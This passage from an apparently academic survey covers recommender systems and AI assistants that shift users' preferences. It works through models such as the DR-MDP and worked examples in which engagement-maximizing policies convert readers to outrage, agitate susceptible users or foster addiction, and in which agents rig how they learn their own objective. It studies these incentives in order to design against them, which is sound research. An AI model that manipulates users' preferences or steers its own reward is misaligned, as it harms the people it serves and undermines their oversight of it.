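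Maximizing affinity is therefore almost trivial in this model. The recommender only has to find an item that the user likes a little and repeat it, and its total loss compared with perfect recommendations stays below a constant however long it runs. Dean and Morgenstern compare this objective with a second one, $p_t^\top p_0$, which rewards keeping the user's preference close to its starting point. The user in the example ends with an affinity near 1 for the repeated item, but that outcome scores only 0.17 on the second objective. The recommender can do well on the second objective by drawing items at random from a mixture that keeps the preference roughly in place. Dean and Morgenstern show how to compute such a mixture if the available content is varied enough and the initial preference is known. They also give conditions under which the recommender can work out the initial preference from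 ratings, although each item it shows to get a rating also moves the preference.

Under this rule, an outrage item would push a calm reader further from outrage because the reader dislikes it, whereas in the news example the same item pulls half of the calm readers toward outrage. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from earlier theoretical work on political polarization and did not estimate it from user data, so choosing between such rules requires evidence from outside the model.

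Repetition can also make people tired of things. *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React* (Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath, 2016) models a music listener who doesn't want to hear a song again too soon. Each song has its own two-state POMDP, in which the listener's interest is either high or low. Playing the song always sets interest to low. At each step without it, low interest returns to high with probability $q$ (here a number, not an item), and high interest stays high. The system earns one point for playing a song when interest is high, and one point with probability $\rho$ when interest is low. If it doesn't play the song, it earns $\lambda$, which stands in for the value of playing something else. Such models are called restless bandits because the options keep changing even when the agent doesn't choose them.

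If $\pi$ is the system's belief that interest is low, then $\pi$ becomes 1 after the song plays and $(1-q)\pi$ after a step without it. The listener's like or dislike has no effect on this belief, because playing the song resets interest either way. The system just counts the steps since the last play. Its best policy is to wait $k$ steps, play the song and start again, where $k$ maximizes the average reward

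$$\frac{\lambda k+1-(1-\rho)(1-q)^k}{k+1}.$$

For instance, with $q=0.2$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the best wait is six steps. The policy manages the listener's interest, which few people would call manipulation. Meshram and colleagues include the action in the transition function because recommending something changes the user's state of mind and so affects later responses, a reason that applies far beyond music.

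Listeners can also differ in $q$ and $\rho$. The system can learn these numbers by repeatedly sampling a pair from its current belief, using the best waiting time for that pair once, and updating on the response. So a single model can contain both a changing preference state and a fixed type that determines how that state changes.

A follow-up paper, *A Hidden Markov Restless Multi-armed Bandit Model for Playout Recommendation Systems* (Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath, 2017), adds songs that have the opposite effect, called "viral" items. Playing a viral item always sets interest to high, and at each step without it, high interest falls to low with some probability. Suppose a listener likes such a song with probability 0.1 at low interest and 0.9 at high interest. If interest starts low, the first play will probably fail, but each consecutive play after that has a 0.9 chance of success. An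 agent that looks only one step ahead would choose any song with better immediate odds instead. In the paper's numerical experiments, a policy that accounted for such later effects beat a short-sighted one in many cases.

All of these systems show one item at a time and change the preference by a simple rule. The model in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) has neither restriction. Its recommender shows a menu of several items, and the user picks one with probabilities that depend on a memory of past picks, in which recent picks can count for more. Preference can be a nonlinear function of this memory, so that, for instance, buying one item makes a related item more attractive. The recommender observes every pick and is given the rule for how memory fades, so it can compute the memory exactly. The functions that turn memory into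 preference are constant but unknown to the recommender.

A menu gives the recommender less control than a single item does. If a user finds all items equally attractive and each menu has five, even an item that appears on every menu gets only a fifth of the picks. But the user's memory can make up for this over time. For users whose preferences roughly increase with familiarity, and whose memory is long but fades, Agarwal and Brown construct an algorithm that in the long run gets almost as much reward per round as it would if the user's picks followed the most rewarding of nearly all possible mixtures of items. Within the model, a recommender can therefore steer a user's choices almost anywhere, even if it doesn't know at first how the user's tastes respond. The result depends heavily on the assumption that familiarity breeds liking, which doesn't hold for the bored listener in Meshram and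 colleagues' model.

### A reward function that can change

In a POMDP with a preference state, the reward $R(s,a)$ depends on the preference that the user holds when the agent acts. An outrage item shown to a converted reader is worth 0.9 clicks, and nothing in the reward refers to the calm reader of the day before. The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which Carroll and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, keeps the person's preference separate from the rest of the state, so that a designer can ask how earlier or later selves would evaluate the same event. It is a tuple

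$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions. Each $\theta\in\Theta$ is a possible cognitive state of the person and has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The transition function

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

covers the world and the person together, so an action can change either or both.

The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories is a very small DR-MDP. The world has a single state, and Bob has two cognitive states, "natural" and "influenced". Whichever cognitive state he is in, his next one is "influenced" if the system shows him conspiracy content and "natural" if it does nothing. The influence on Bob is therefore reversible, unlike the conversion of the news readers. Showing him the content has a reward of $-100$ under his natural reward function and $100$ under his influenced one.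 The definition includes both values, and the designer has to decide which one counts by choosing an objective.

The tuple has no observations, so it describes how a person's evaluations change but not how an agent would learn about them. A system that observes only Bob's clicks would also need an observation function and a belief over $\theta$, as in a POMDP.

### A recommender trained on simulated users

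Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a recommender whose users' preferences changed and scored its choices by more than one version of those preferences. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user's engagement with an item is the inner product of a preference vector $u_t$ and an item vector $x_t$. The preference is part of a larger internal state $z_t$, which can also include, for example, what the user expects to see next. At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a list of items. The user picks one, and the internal state moves with probability

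$$\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,\text{slate}_t).$$

This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces observations, except that the probabilities of each change depend on the recommender's slates. The policy chooses each slate based on the history so far, so these probabilities vary from step to step.

A company that runs a recommender records slates and picks but not preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer users' preferences and how they change. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. They assumed a known formula for how people choose, which turns this distribution into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded picks. To forecast the effects of a new policy, one lets the policy choose a slate, samples a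 pick from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging over many such runs gives an estimate, before deployment, of what users' preferences would become under the policy.

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated interactions of 10 steps each and validated it on another 2,500. On the validation data, the network inferred preferences almost as well as exact inference using the true rules for how preferences change. It also did well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong formula for how people choose.

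Carroll and colleagues simulated the users because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. Preferences and items were represented as directions on a circle, and users started out near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences that would give them more engagement with the feeds they expected, which they assumed would resemble the most common items in the current feed. This rule is adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. The researchers also made users choose less randomly if their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, and least randomly near 270. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users to 270 degrees. The researchers state that they chose the setting so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and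 that not every real setting will have this property.

They trained a myopic policy, which maximizes engagement at the current step only, and a reinforcement learning (RL) policy, which also counts engagement at later steps. They then scored the items users picked under each policy by the preferences users held at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed random slates. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, which is one way to define "doing nothing".

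| Total score by | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The figures here are averages over 1,000 simulated interactions. The policies trained directly on the simulated users, so errors in the learned network don't affect the results. Without a penalty, the RL policy scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic policy. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items they picked under RL were worth about zero ($-0.08$, compared with 1.99 under the myopic policy). The RL policy had moved most users' preferences to one region of the circle, far from where they started. With random slates, their preferences would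 have drifted the other way, toward 80 degrees.

The myopic policy also shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the RL policy, though less far. It gave no weight to later engagement, so it had no incentive to shift preferences in order to increase that engagement. Making a recommender myopic therefore removes one incentive to influence users, but some of the influence may remain.

For the penalized policies, Carroll and colleagues added the scores in the second and third rows to the training reward, with equal weights. This raised the sum for RL from 6.33 to 16.05. The policy was trained to maximize that sum, so the increase shows that the training worked but not that the sum is a good measure of what is best for users. The separate rows are more informative. The score by initial preferences rose from about zero to 6.21, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues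 call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and it leaves penalized RL with less engagement than the unpenalized myopic policy. Penalized RL also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones. The researchers say they would not want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they use the random-slate score partly to leave room for natural change.

A company could not safely train such policies on real users by trial and error, so Carroll and colleagues also trained them inside the learned network and then tested them on the true simulated users. The sum was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, close to the result of training on the users directly. When they also used the network for scoring, it still ranked the two policies correctly. Its estimate for the penalized policy, 15.15, was nearly right, but its estimate for the unpenalized policy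 was 7.17, more than double the true sum. A company that relied on the network alone would have picked the better policy but underestimated how badly the unpenalized policy served users as judged by their initial preferences. The network's estimate of that score was $-0.80$, and the true score was $-1.24$.

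## When a model can contain an incentive to change preferences

Reinforcement learning raised engagement in that simulation by changing users' tastes. It could do so only because the model let the recommender's slates affect tastes. In a fixed-type model, no reward could have produced this result. Proving this requires a precise definition of influence.

### Influence relative to inaction

Carroll and colleagues define influence within the DR-MDP, where each cognitive state $\theta$ of the person has its own reward function. Over $H$ steps, the person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$. If the system follows an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step, this sequence has the distribution $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$. They call this distribution the *natural reward evolution*. A policy $\pi$ influences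 the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

This condition is demanding because every optimal policy must influence preferences. If even one leaves them alone, there is no incentive in this sense, although training might still arrive at a different optimal policy that changes them. Influence is easier to establish because the comparison covers the whole sequence of preferences, including when they change. If an election would have outraged a reader anyway, an assistant that causes the outrage a week earlier has still influenced that reader. But the comparison is between distributions, so it can miss what happens to individuals. If one calm reader in ten would have become outraged anyway, an assistant that determines which one does may leave the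 distribution unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution because it is hard to specify an inaction policy for real systems. When user types are fixed, the choice of baseline doesn't matter, because every policy produces the same distribution.

### Why no policy can influence a fixed type

Suppose a user's type is $\theta$ with probability $w(\theta)$ and never changes. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen before it chooses action $a_t$, and let the state $s_t$ include clicks and any other observations. The probability of one particular history of types, states and actions is

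$$w(\theta_0)\,\nu(s_0\mid\theta_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-2}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta_t)\,\mathbf{1}[\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t].$$

Here $\nu$ gives the probability of the initial state, and the last factor is 1 if the type stays the same and 0 if it doesn't.

To get the probability of the type sequence alone, one adds up the probabilities of all histories that contain it. It is easiest to start at the end. The probabilities of the last state, $s_{H-1}$, add up to 1 whatever came before, so that factor disappears. The probabilities of the last action, $a_{H-2}$, then also add up to 1, and the policy's factor for that step disappears too. Repeating this back to the first step leaves

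$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=w(\theta_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-2}\mathbf{1}[\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t].$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\pi$, so every policy, including inaction, gives the same distribution of preferences. No policy therefore influences the user, and no objective can create an influence incentive. A finite model always has an optimal policy, so the definition can't hold vacuously. For a continuous hidden parameter, as in a HiP-MDP, integrals replace the sums.

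This argument does not depend on the rewards. Even if a designer gave the news assistant a large reward bonus for every reader who prefers outrage at the end, the assistant would have no incentive to change any reader's preference. In its model, 20% of readers will prefer outrage whatever it does, so the expected bonus is the same for every policy.

The proof also works for exogenous drift. One replaces the factor that keeps the type constant with a rule $p(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)$, and the same summation gives

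$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=w(\theta_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-2}p(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t).$$

Preferences now change, perhaps a great deal, but they change in the same way under every policy.

Drift may also depend on outside events such as an election. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, define a general model that covers this. They split the state into a controllable part $x$ and an exogenous part $z$, with

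$$p(x',z'\mid x,z,a)=p(x'\mid x,z,a)\,p(z'\mid z).$$

The exogenous part, $z$, can affect everything else but depends only on its own past. If $z$ contains both the reader's preference and the events that drive it, the same proof still holds. Maran and colleagues use this structure to speed up learning. An agent that can't affect $z$ doesn't have to experiment to learn how $z$ changes, because it observes the same process under any policy.

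Their examples show that exogeneity is often an approximation. A small investor's trades barely move a share price. The flow of water into a reservoir is independent of how much the operator releases only if one ignores evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area. Treating preferences as exogenous is harder to defend for a personal assistant that one person talks to every day.

### What an incentive usually requires

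If an action can affect the next preference, the last factor becomes $p(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t,a_t)$. The policy no longer drops out of the sum, so it can influence future preferences. Whether it has an incentive to do so depends on the objective.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how a decision, the agent's utility and other variables affect one another. They say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy, some other decision would change the expected utility even if it acted only through $X$. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

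$$\text{decision}\rightarrow X\rightarrow\text{utility}.$$

The path shows that an incentive is possible for some choice of numbers, but not how strong the incentive is or whether it exists for the particular numbers used.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. It might be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the recommender could gain by stirring up emotions. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts can still change the user, but the change no longer affects the reward. This works only if the predictions describe the original user, so they suggest training the separate model to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw it on its own.

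A designer can therefore remove the path at either link. Fixed types and exogenous drift remove the link from the action to the later preference. The other link depends on whose evaluation the objective uses. Carroll and colleagues distinguish *real-time reward*, which evaluates each step by the preferences the person holds at that step, from *initial reward*, which evaluates every step by the preferences the person held at the start:

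$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A recommender that maximizes clicks as they arrive is maximizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. If the user's type is fixed, $\theta_t=\theta_0$ at every step and the two sums are equal, so a designer who assumes fixed types never has to choose between them.

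*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the second link for any "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. In its simplest example, an agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push a person off a shorter path into a river and take that path instead. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. The path-specific objective evaluates the agent's plan as if the person were still on the shorter path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent can still respond to where the person is, but has no incentive to move them.

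### A ten-item example

The news assistant example shows how much the choice of model and objective can matter. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there is no click noise, so a reader's response to any item reveals their current preference. A calm item earns 1 point from a calm reader, an outrage item earns 3 points from an outrage reader, and a mismatch earns nothing. As before, 20% of readers initially prefer outrage, and the assistant shows ten items.

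If types are fixed, the assistant should start with a calm item, which earns 0.8 points on average. The first item reveals the reader's type, so the assistant can match the other nine to it. Each of those earns 1 point from a calm reader and 3 from an outrage reader, or 1.4 on average. The expected total is $0.8+9\times1.4=13.4$, compared with 13.2 if the assistant starts with an outrage item. Either way, 20% of readers prefer outrage at the end.

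If outrage items convert calm readers as before, permanently and with probability 0.5, the best policy with real-time reward is to show everyone outrage items from the beginning. Readers who already preferred outrage give 30 points each. Readers who started calm give nothing for the first item, but half of them have turned by the second and three quarters by the third, and they average 24.0 points over ten items. The average across all readers is 25.2, and 99.9% of them prefer outrage at the end. Starting with one calm item to learn each reader's preference would reduce that average to 23.0, even with the best possible continuation.

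The plan that earned 13.4 is still available and earns the same, because it never shows an outrage item to a calm reader. It is also the best plan that doesn't influence anyone. The incentive to influence is therefore worth 11.8 points per reader.

With initial reward, that plan becomes optimal again. The assistant scores nothing for showing an outrage item to a reader who began calm, even if the reader now loves it. Showing everyone outrage scores only 6.0, all of it from the 20% who preferred outrage at the start. No plan can score more than 13.4, because the first item can add at most 0.8 on average and each later item at most 1.4.

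The table adds the election as a case of exogenous drift. The election now causes half of the remaining calm readers to stop being calm after each item. The totals for the first two cases use real-time reward.

| | Fixed type | Exogenous drift | Action-driven change, initial reward | Action-driven change, real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can actions affect later preferences? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
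| Best plan | Calm first, then match | Calm first, then outrage | Calm first, then match | Always outrage |
| Expected points | 13.4 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 25.2 |
| Prefer outrage at the end | 20% | 99.9% | 20% | 99.9% |
| Prefer outrage at the end if the assistant does nothing | 20% | 99.9% | 20% | 20% |
| Influence incentive | Impossible | Impossible | None in this example | Yes |

The drifting readers and the readers the assistant converts end up with the same preferences, and the assistant earns almost the same from them. The two groups differ in what would have happened without the assistant.

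The incentive also depends on matches with outrage readers earning three times as many points as matches with calm readers. If both kinds of match earned 1 point, starting with a calm item and then matching each reader's preference would give 9.8 points, and always showing outrage would give 8.4. Actions would still affect preferences, and preferences would still affect the objective, but converting readers would only lose points.

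It isn't always clear that such a comparison between preferences is meaningful. If the points are advertising revenue, 3 is more than 1. If they represent satisfaction, adding them makes sense only if the calm reader's satisfaction and the converted reader's can be measured on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which adding points across two states leads to an odd result. A person in their original state assigns 5 points to inaction and 0 to an influencing action. In the influenced state, which lasts only as long as the system keeps influencing them, they assign 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. In both states, the person would rather the system did nothing. But with real-time reward, the system earns the most points by influencing them at every step except the last, which yields 185 points over ten steps, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

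### Influence under initial reward

The initial-reward objective worked for the news assistant because a reader's later preference affected only clicks, which the objective ignores. In other models, this objective can itself create an influence incentive.

Carroll and colleagues adapt one such case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each step at $-10$. An assistant that maximizes initial reward should make him a poet and keep him at it indefinitely, while one that maximizes real-time reward should leave him alone.

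The initial-reward assistant gains nothing from Derek's new dislike of poetry, which is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects, so on their definition the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on Derek's preferences. Carroll and colleagues include side effects, so on their definition the assistant has an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes his preferences. Even rewarding a system only for behaving randomly creates an influence incentive on this definition if random behavior shifts people's preferences. They chose the broader definition because side effects can't be assumed harmless, and they point out that this assumption fails for the simulated recommender in *Path-Specific Objectives* itself.

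In another of their examples, changing a person's preference is a means of changing his behavior. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that maximizes initial reward should make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which his original self rates as perfect (0) and his new self rates at $-5$. The path runs from the assistant's action to Charlie's goal, then to how much he drinks, and then to the initial reward. An objective that ignores people's later preferences can therefore still create an incentive to change them, because it can depend on people's later behavior.

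Initial reward can also give a system an incentive to stop people from changing. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system with this objective has an incentive to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his natural state if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in a cooperative cooking game. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and delivering either item makes the player enjoy that task more. If a player starts out enjoying only plates, a robot with initial reward has an incentive to stop them from ever handling an onion, since they might come to like it and then spend less time on plates. With real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and learns to enjoy onions, because each dish requires three onion deliveries and only one plate delivery.

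A designer could instead maximize real-time reward but allow only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. For the news assistant, this again gives the plan that earns 13.4. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. The rule would also exclude influence that people want from a teacher or a therapist. Kanwal and Tran would rather designers regulate influence than eliminate it, which requires someone to decide which preference changes are acceptable.

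### Short and long horizons

Researchers disagree about whether a system should plan far ahead. Some have argued for short horizons to avoid influence incentives, while others have found such incentives at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It can make new kinds of influence possible, leave enough time for influence to make up for the reward it initially loses, and reveal later losses of reward from influence.

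The news example shows how later rewards can make up for an early loss. Suppose the assistant's objective is real-time reward and it knows the reader is calm. With one item left, a calm item earns 1 point and an outrage item earns nothing. With two left, calm items earn 2 points and outrage items earn 1.5 on average. With three, calm items earn 3 and outrage items earn 3.75, so influencing the reader increases total reward once the horizon reaches three steps. The threshold also happens to be three steps for Bob, whose first exposure to conspiracy theories reduces reward by as much as each later one increases it.

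For a new reader whose type the assistant doesn't know, influence earns more points with only two steps. Starting with outrage earns 2.4 points, while starting with calm earns 2.2. The assistant sacrifices fewer points by trying influence here because the outrage item might already suit the reader. When persuasion is weaker, influence needs more steps to earn more points. If each outrage item has a 5% chance of converting a reader the assistant knows to be calm, it takes at least thirteen steps.

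In Carroll and colleagues' example, a clickbait item initially gets more reward than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the reward from later items. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows clickbait to every user who isn't yet disillusioned. If it plans two or more steps ahead and replans at each step, it always shows news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

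"Horizon" can mean how far ahead a system plans or how long the interaction lasts. If the interaction actually ends after a given number of items, even a recommender that plans to the end gains by making the last one clickbait, because there are no later items on which this could lower its reward.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple class of DR-MDPs in which the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens at random, and the person can change from the original state to the other but not back. Let $\bar r$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step. If some policy earns a higher $\bar r$ after the change than any policy can earn without causing it, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

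This happens because the change takes a limited number of steps, so the influencing policy loses only a limited amount of reward while making it. Afterwards, it earns on average some $\delta>0$ more per step than a competing policy. Its lead grows roughly as $\delta H$ over a horizon of $H$ steps and eventually exceeds the initial loss. There are only finitely many competing policies, so beyond some horizon it outperforms all of them.

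The news example is outside this class because conversion is random, but the calculation is similar. Over $n$ items, always showing outrage to a reader who starts out calm earns $3n-6+6/2^n$ points on average, while always showing calm items earns $n$. The average gain from showing outrage is therefore 2 points per item, minus at most 6 points lost to the delay before the reader converts.

The theorem doesn't apply if the reward from influence is high for a while and then drops. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In another construction, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. The theorem's condition fails in that case because both ways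 of acting earn the same long-run average reward.

Changing the horizon can also replace one kind of influence with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait. The longer horizon gives the system enough time to learn to addict users.

### Agents that learn their own objective

So far the objective has specified whose preferences count, and the agent has had to infer them. An agent can also treat whatever it learns as its objective, in which case it may be able to steer the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this steering. It describes a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ that the process gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h_n$.

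The process is *uninfluenceable* if it only finds out facts about the environment. Formally, let $\mu$ be a possible environment and $\xi$ the prior over environments. There must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns a distribution over reward functions to each environment, such that for every history

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The weaker property is being *unriggable*. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected result

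$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. An agent with an unriggable process can't expect to push its objective in a chosen direction.

An agent that learns a fixed user type by Bayes' rule has an uninfluenceable process. The type is part of the environment, $\eta$ assigns each type its own reward function, and the agent weights these reward functions by its belief about the type. Uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For the news assistant with fixed types, unriggability is the martingale property of its belief.

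Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as their objective. A banker earns 10 points and a doctor earns 1.

- If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career, so no fact about the environment settles it.
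- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

An agent with a riggable process may act against every objective it could adopt. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10-1$ is more than $1$, although asking the father would have been better under either one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of its reward functions.

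They trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with the riggable process avoided asking either of them and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this plan at 4.9 points because, without an answer, it still gave banking half the weight. The plan was worth $-0.1$ under the reward function the agent would have learned by asking.

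An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in subtler ways. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its objective is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its objective, so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing its objective, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that any unriggable process leads to the same optimal behavior as some uninfluenceable one with a larger set of environments, but the matching reward functions can be strange. In the example of the parents who answer independently, one such function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

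A thought experiment about an envelope illustrates how to avoid an incentive to change preferences. If an agent has to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the objective. If it has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If the objective is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't affect the objective. For a user's preferences, these three objectives correspond to what the user wanted at the start, what they will want at the end, and what they would have come to want without the system.

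Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" to describe a person's preferences, while Armstrong and colleagues use it to describe how an agent learns its objective. An assistant that correctly infers Derek's initial ambition and acts on it has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it still changes his preferences. Conversely, no student's preferences could change in the tutoring experiment, but the learning process was riggable because the teacher could push the estimates of the students' types.

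## How fixed-type models can still contain manipulation

The proof that no policy can influence a fixed type applies only to the variable the designer chose as the type. A model of a user usually also has parts that can change, such as the user's mood, habits or beliefs about the world. An agent can have an incentive to change those while the type stays fixed.

### Constant susceptibility and a changing mood

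Suppose the news assistant can see a reader's mood, perhaps from how fast they scroll, and that mood determines what they click. A calm reader gives 1 point for a calm item and nothing for an outrage item. An agitated reader gives 3 points for an outrage item and nothing for a calm one. Every reader starts calm. The assistant can't see how susceptible a reader is. For half of readers, each outrage item has a 0.5 chance of making them agitated for the rest of the session. The other half stay calm whatever they see.

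The type is now the reader's susceptibility, which never changes. This model satisfies even the original definition of a HiP-MDP, because both types share one reward function, the assistant observes the mood, and the hidden parameter affects only how the mood changes. (The model of patients with HIV had the same structure. Their physiology was constant, and the whole point of treatment was to change their blood markers.)

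Over ten items, showing only calm items earns 10 points. The assistant does better by trying outrage on everyone. If it gives up after $k$ failed attempts and shows calm items from then on, it earns $10-k$ points from a reader who can't be agitated. From a susceptible reader it earns, on average,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{3(10-j)}{2^j}+\frac{10-k}{2^k}.$$

The best number of attempts is three, which earns 7 points from the first kind of reader and 23 from the second, or 15 on average. About 44% of readers end up agitated, and none would have been if the assistant had left them alone.

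The assistant's belief about susceptibility is still a martingale. It starts at 0.50, falls to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11 after one, two and three failed attempts to agitate the reader, and jumps to 1 if an attempt succeeds. But the assistant now uses what it learns to decide whom to keep provoking. If it knew every reader's susceptibility from the start, it would show outrage only to susceptible readers and earn 17 points on average. Better inference about the constant type would let the assistant target its influence more precisely.

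Whether this model contains an influence incentive, as defined for DR-MDPs, depends on whether the designer assigns mood to the person's cognitive state $\theta$ or to the external state $s$. If mood is part of $\theta$, there is an incentive, because every optimal policy agitates some readers. If it is part of $s$, there is no influence under that definition. The choice doesn't change any of the model's probabilities or rewards. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to learn a DR-MDP from data has to choose such a boundary.

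### Fixed traits and learned habits

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated social media users who have constant traits but learn from experience. Each user estimates the value of an action in two ways and combines the estimates:

$$Q_{MX}(s,a)=\beta\,Q_{MB}(s,a)+(1-\beta)\,Q_{MF}(s,a).$$

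$Q_{MB}$ comes from planning ahead and $Q_{MF}$ from habit. A user with a low weight $\beta$ acts mostly out of habit. Users also differ in how content affects them. In one population most content is addictive, in another most is not, and a third population has some of each. These traits stay constant during a simulation, while $Q_{MB}$ and $Q_{MF}$ change as the user learns.

In the model, users can pursue their well-being, wait, or take an action that offers short-term reward at the risk of later penalties. For example, a brief visit to social media can turn into a long one with unpleasant aftereffects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. When the recommender only maximized engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left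 the platform. Few users in either population settled into moderate use.

The researchers then paired an engagement module, which earns a point for each accepted recommendation, with a second module that earns a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use. This reduced addictive behavior, but many users eventually left altogether. Moderate use became more stable when the engagement module learned more slowly, and more stable still when both modules learned from every interaction.

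If a designer had defined the type as $\beta$ plus the user's sensitivity to content, the type would have stayed fixed, and some users would still have become addicted. The study doesn't show that the recommender planned to cause addiction. Its modules are bandit algorithms, which favor items that recently produced high rewards and don't plan ahead for how the user will learn from them. They track shifting preferences by giving recent feedback more weight, whether or not the recommender caused the shift. So the result is closer to that of the myopic recommender in the earlier simulation, which moved preferences without an incentive to do so. The extended abstract reports its results in words, without effect sizes, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't indicate how strong it would be in real people.

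### Turning a changing preference into a constant type

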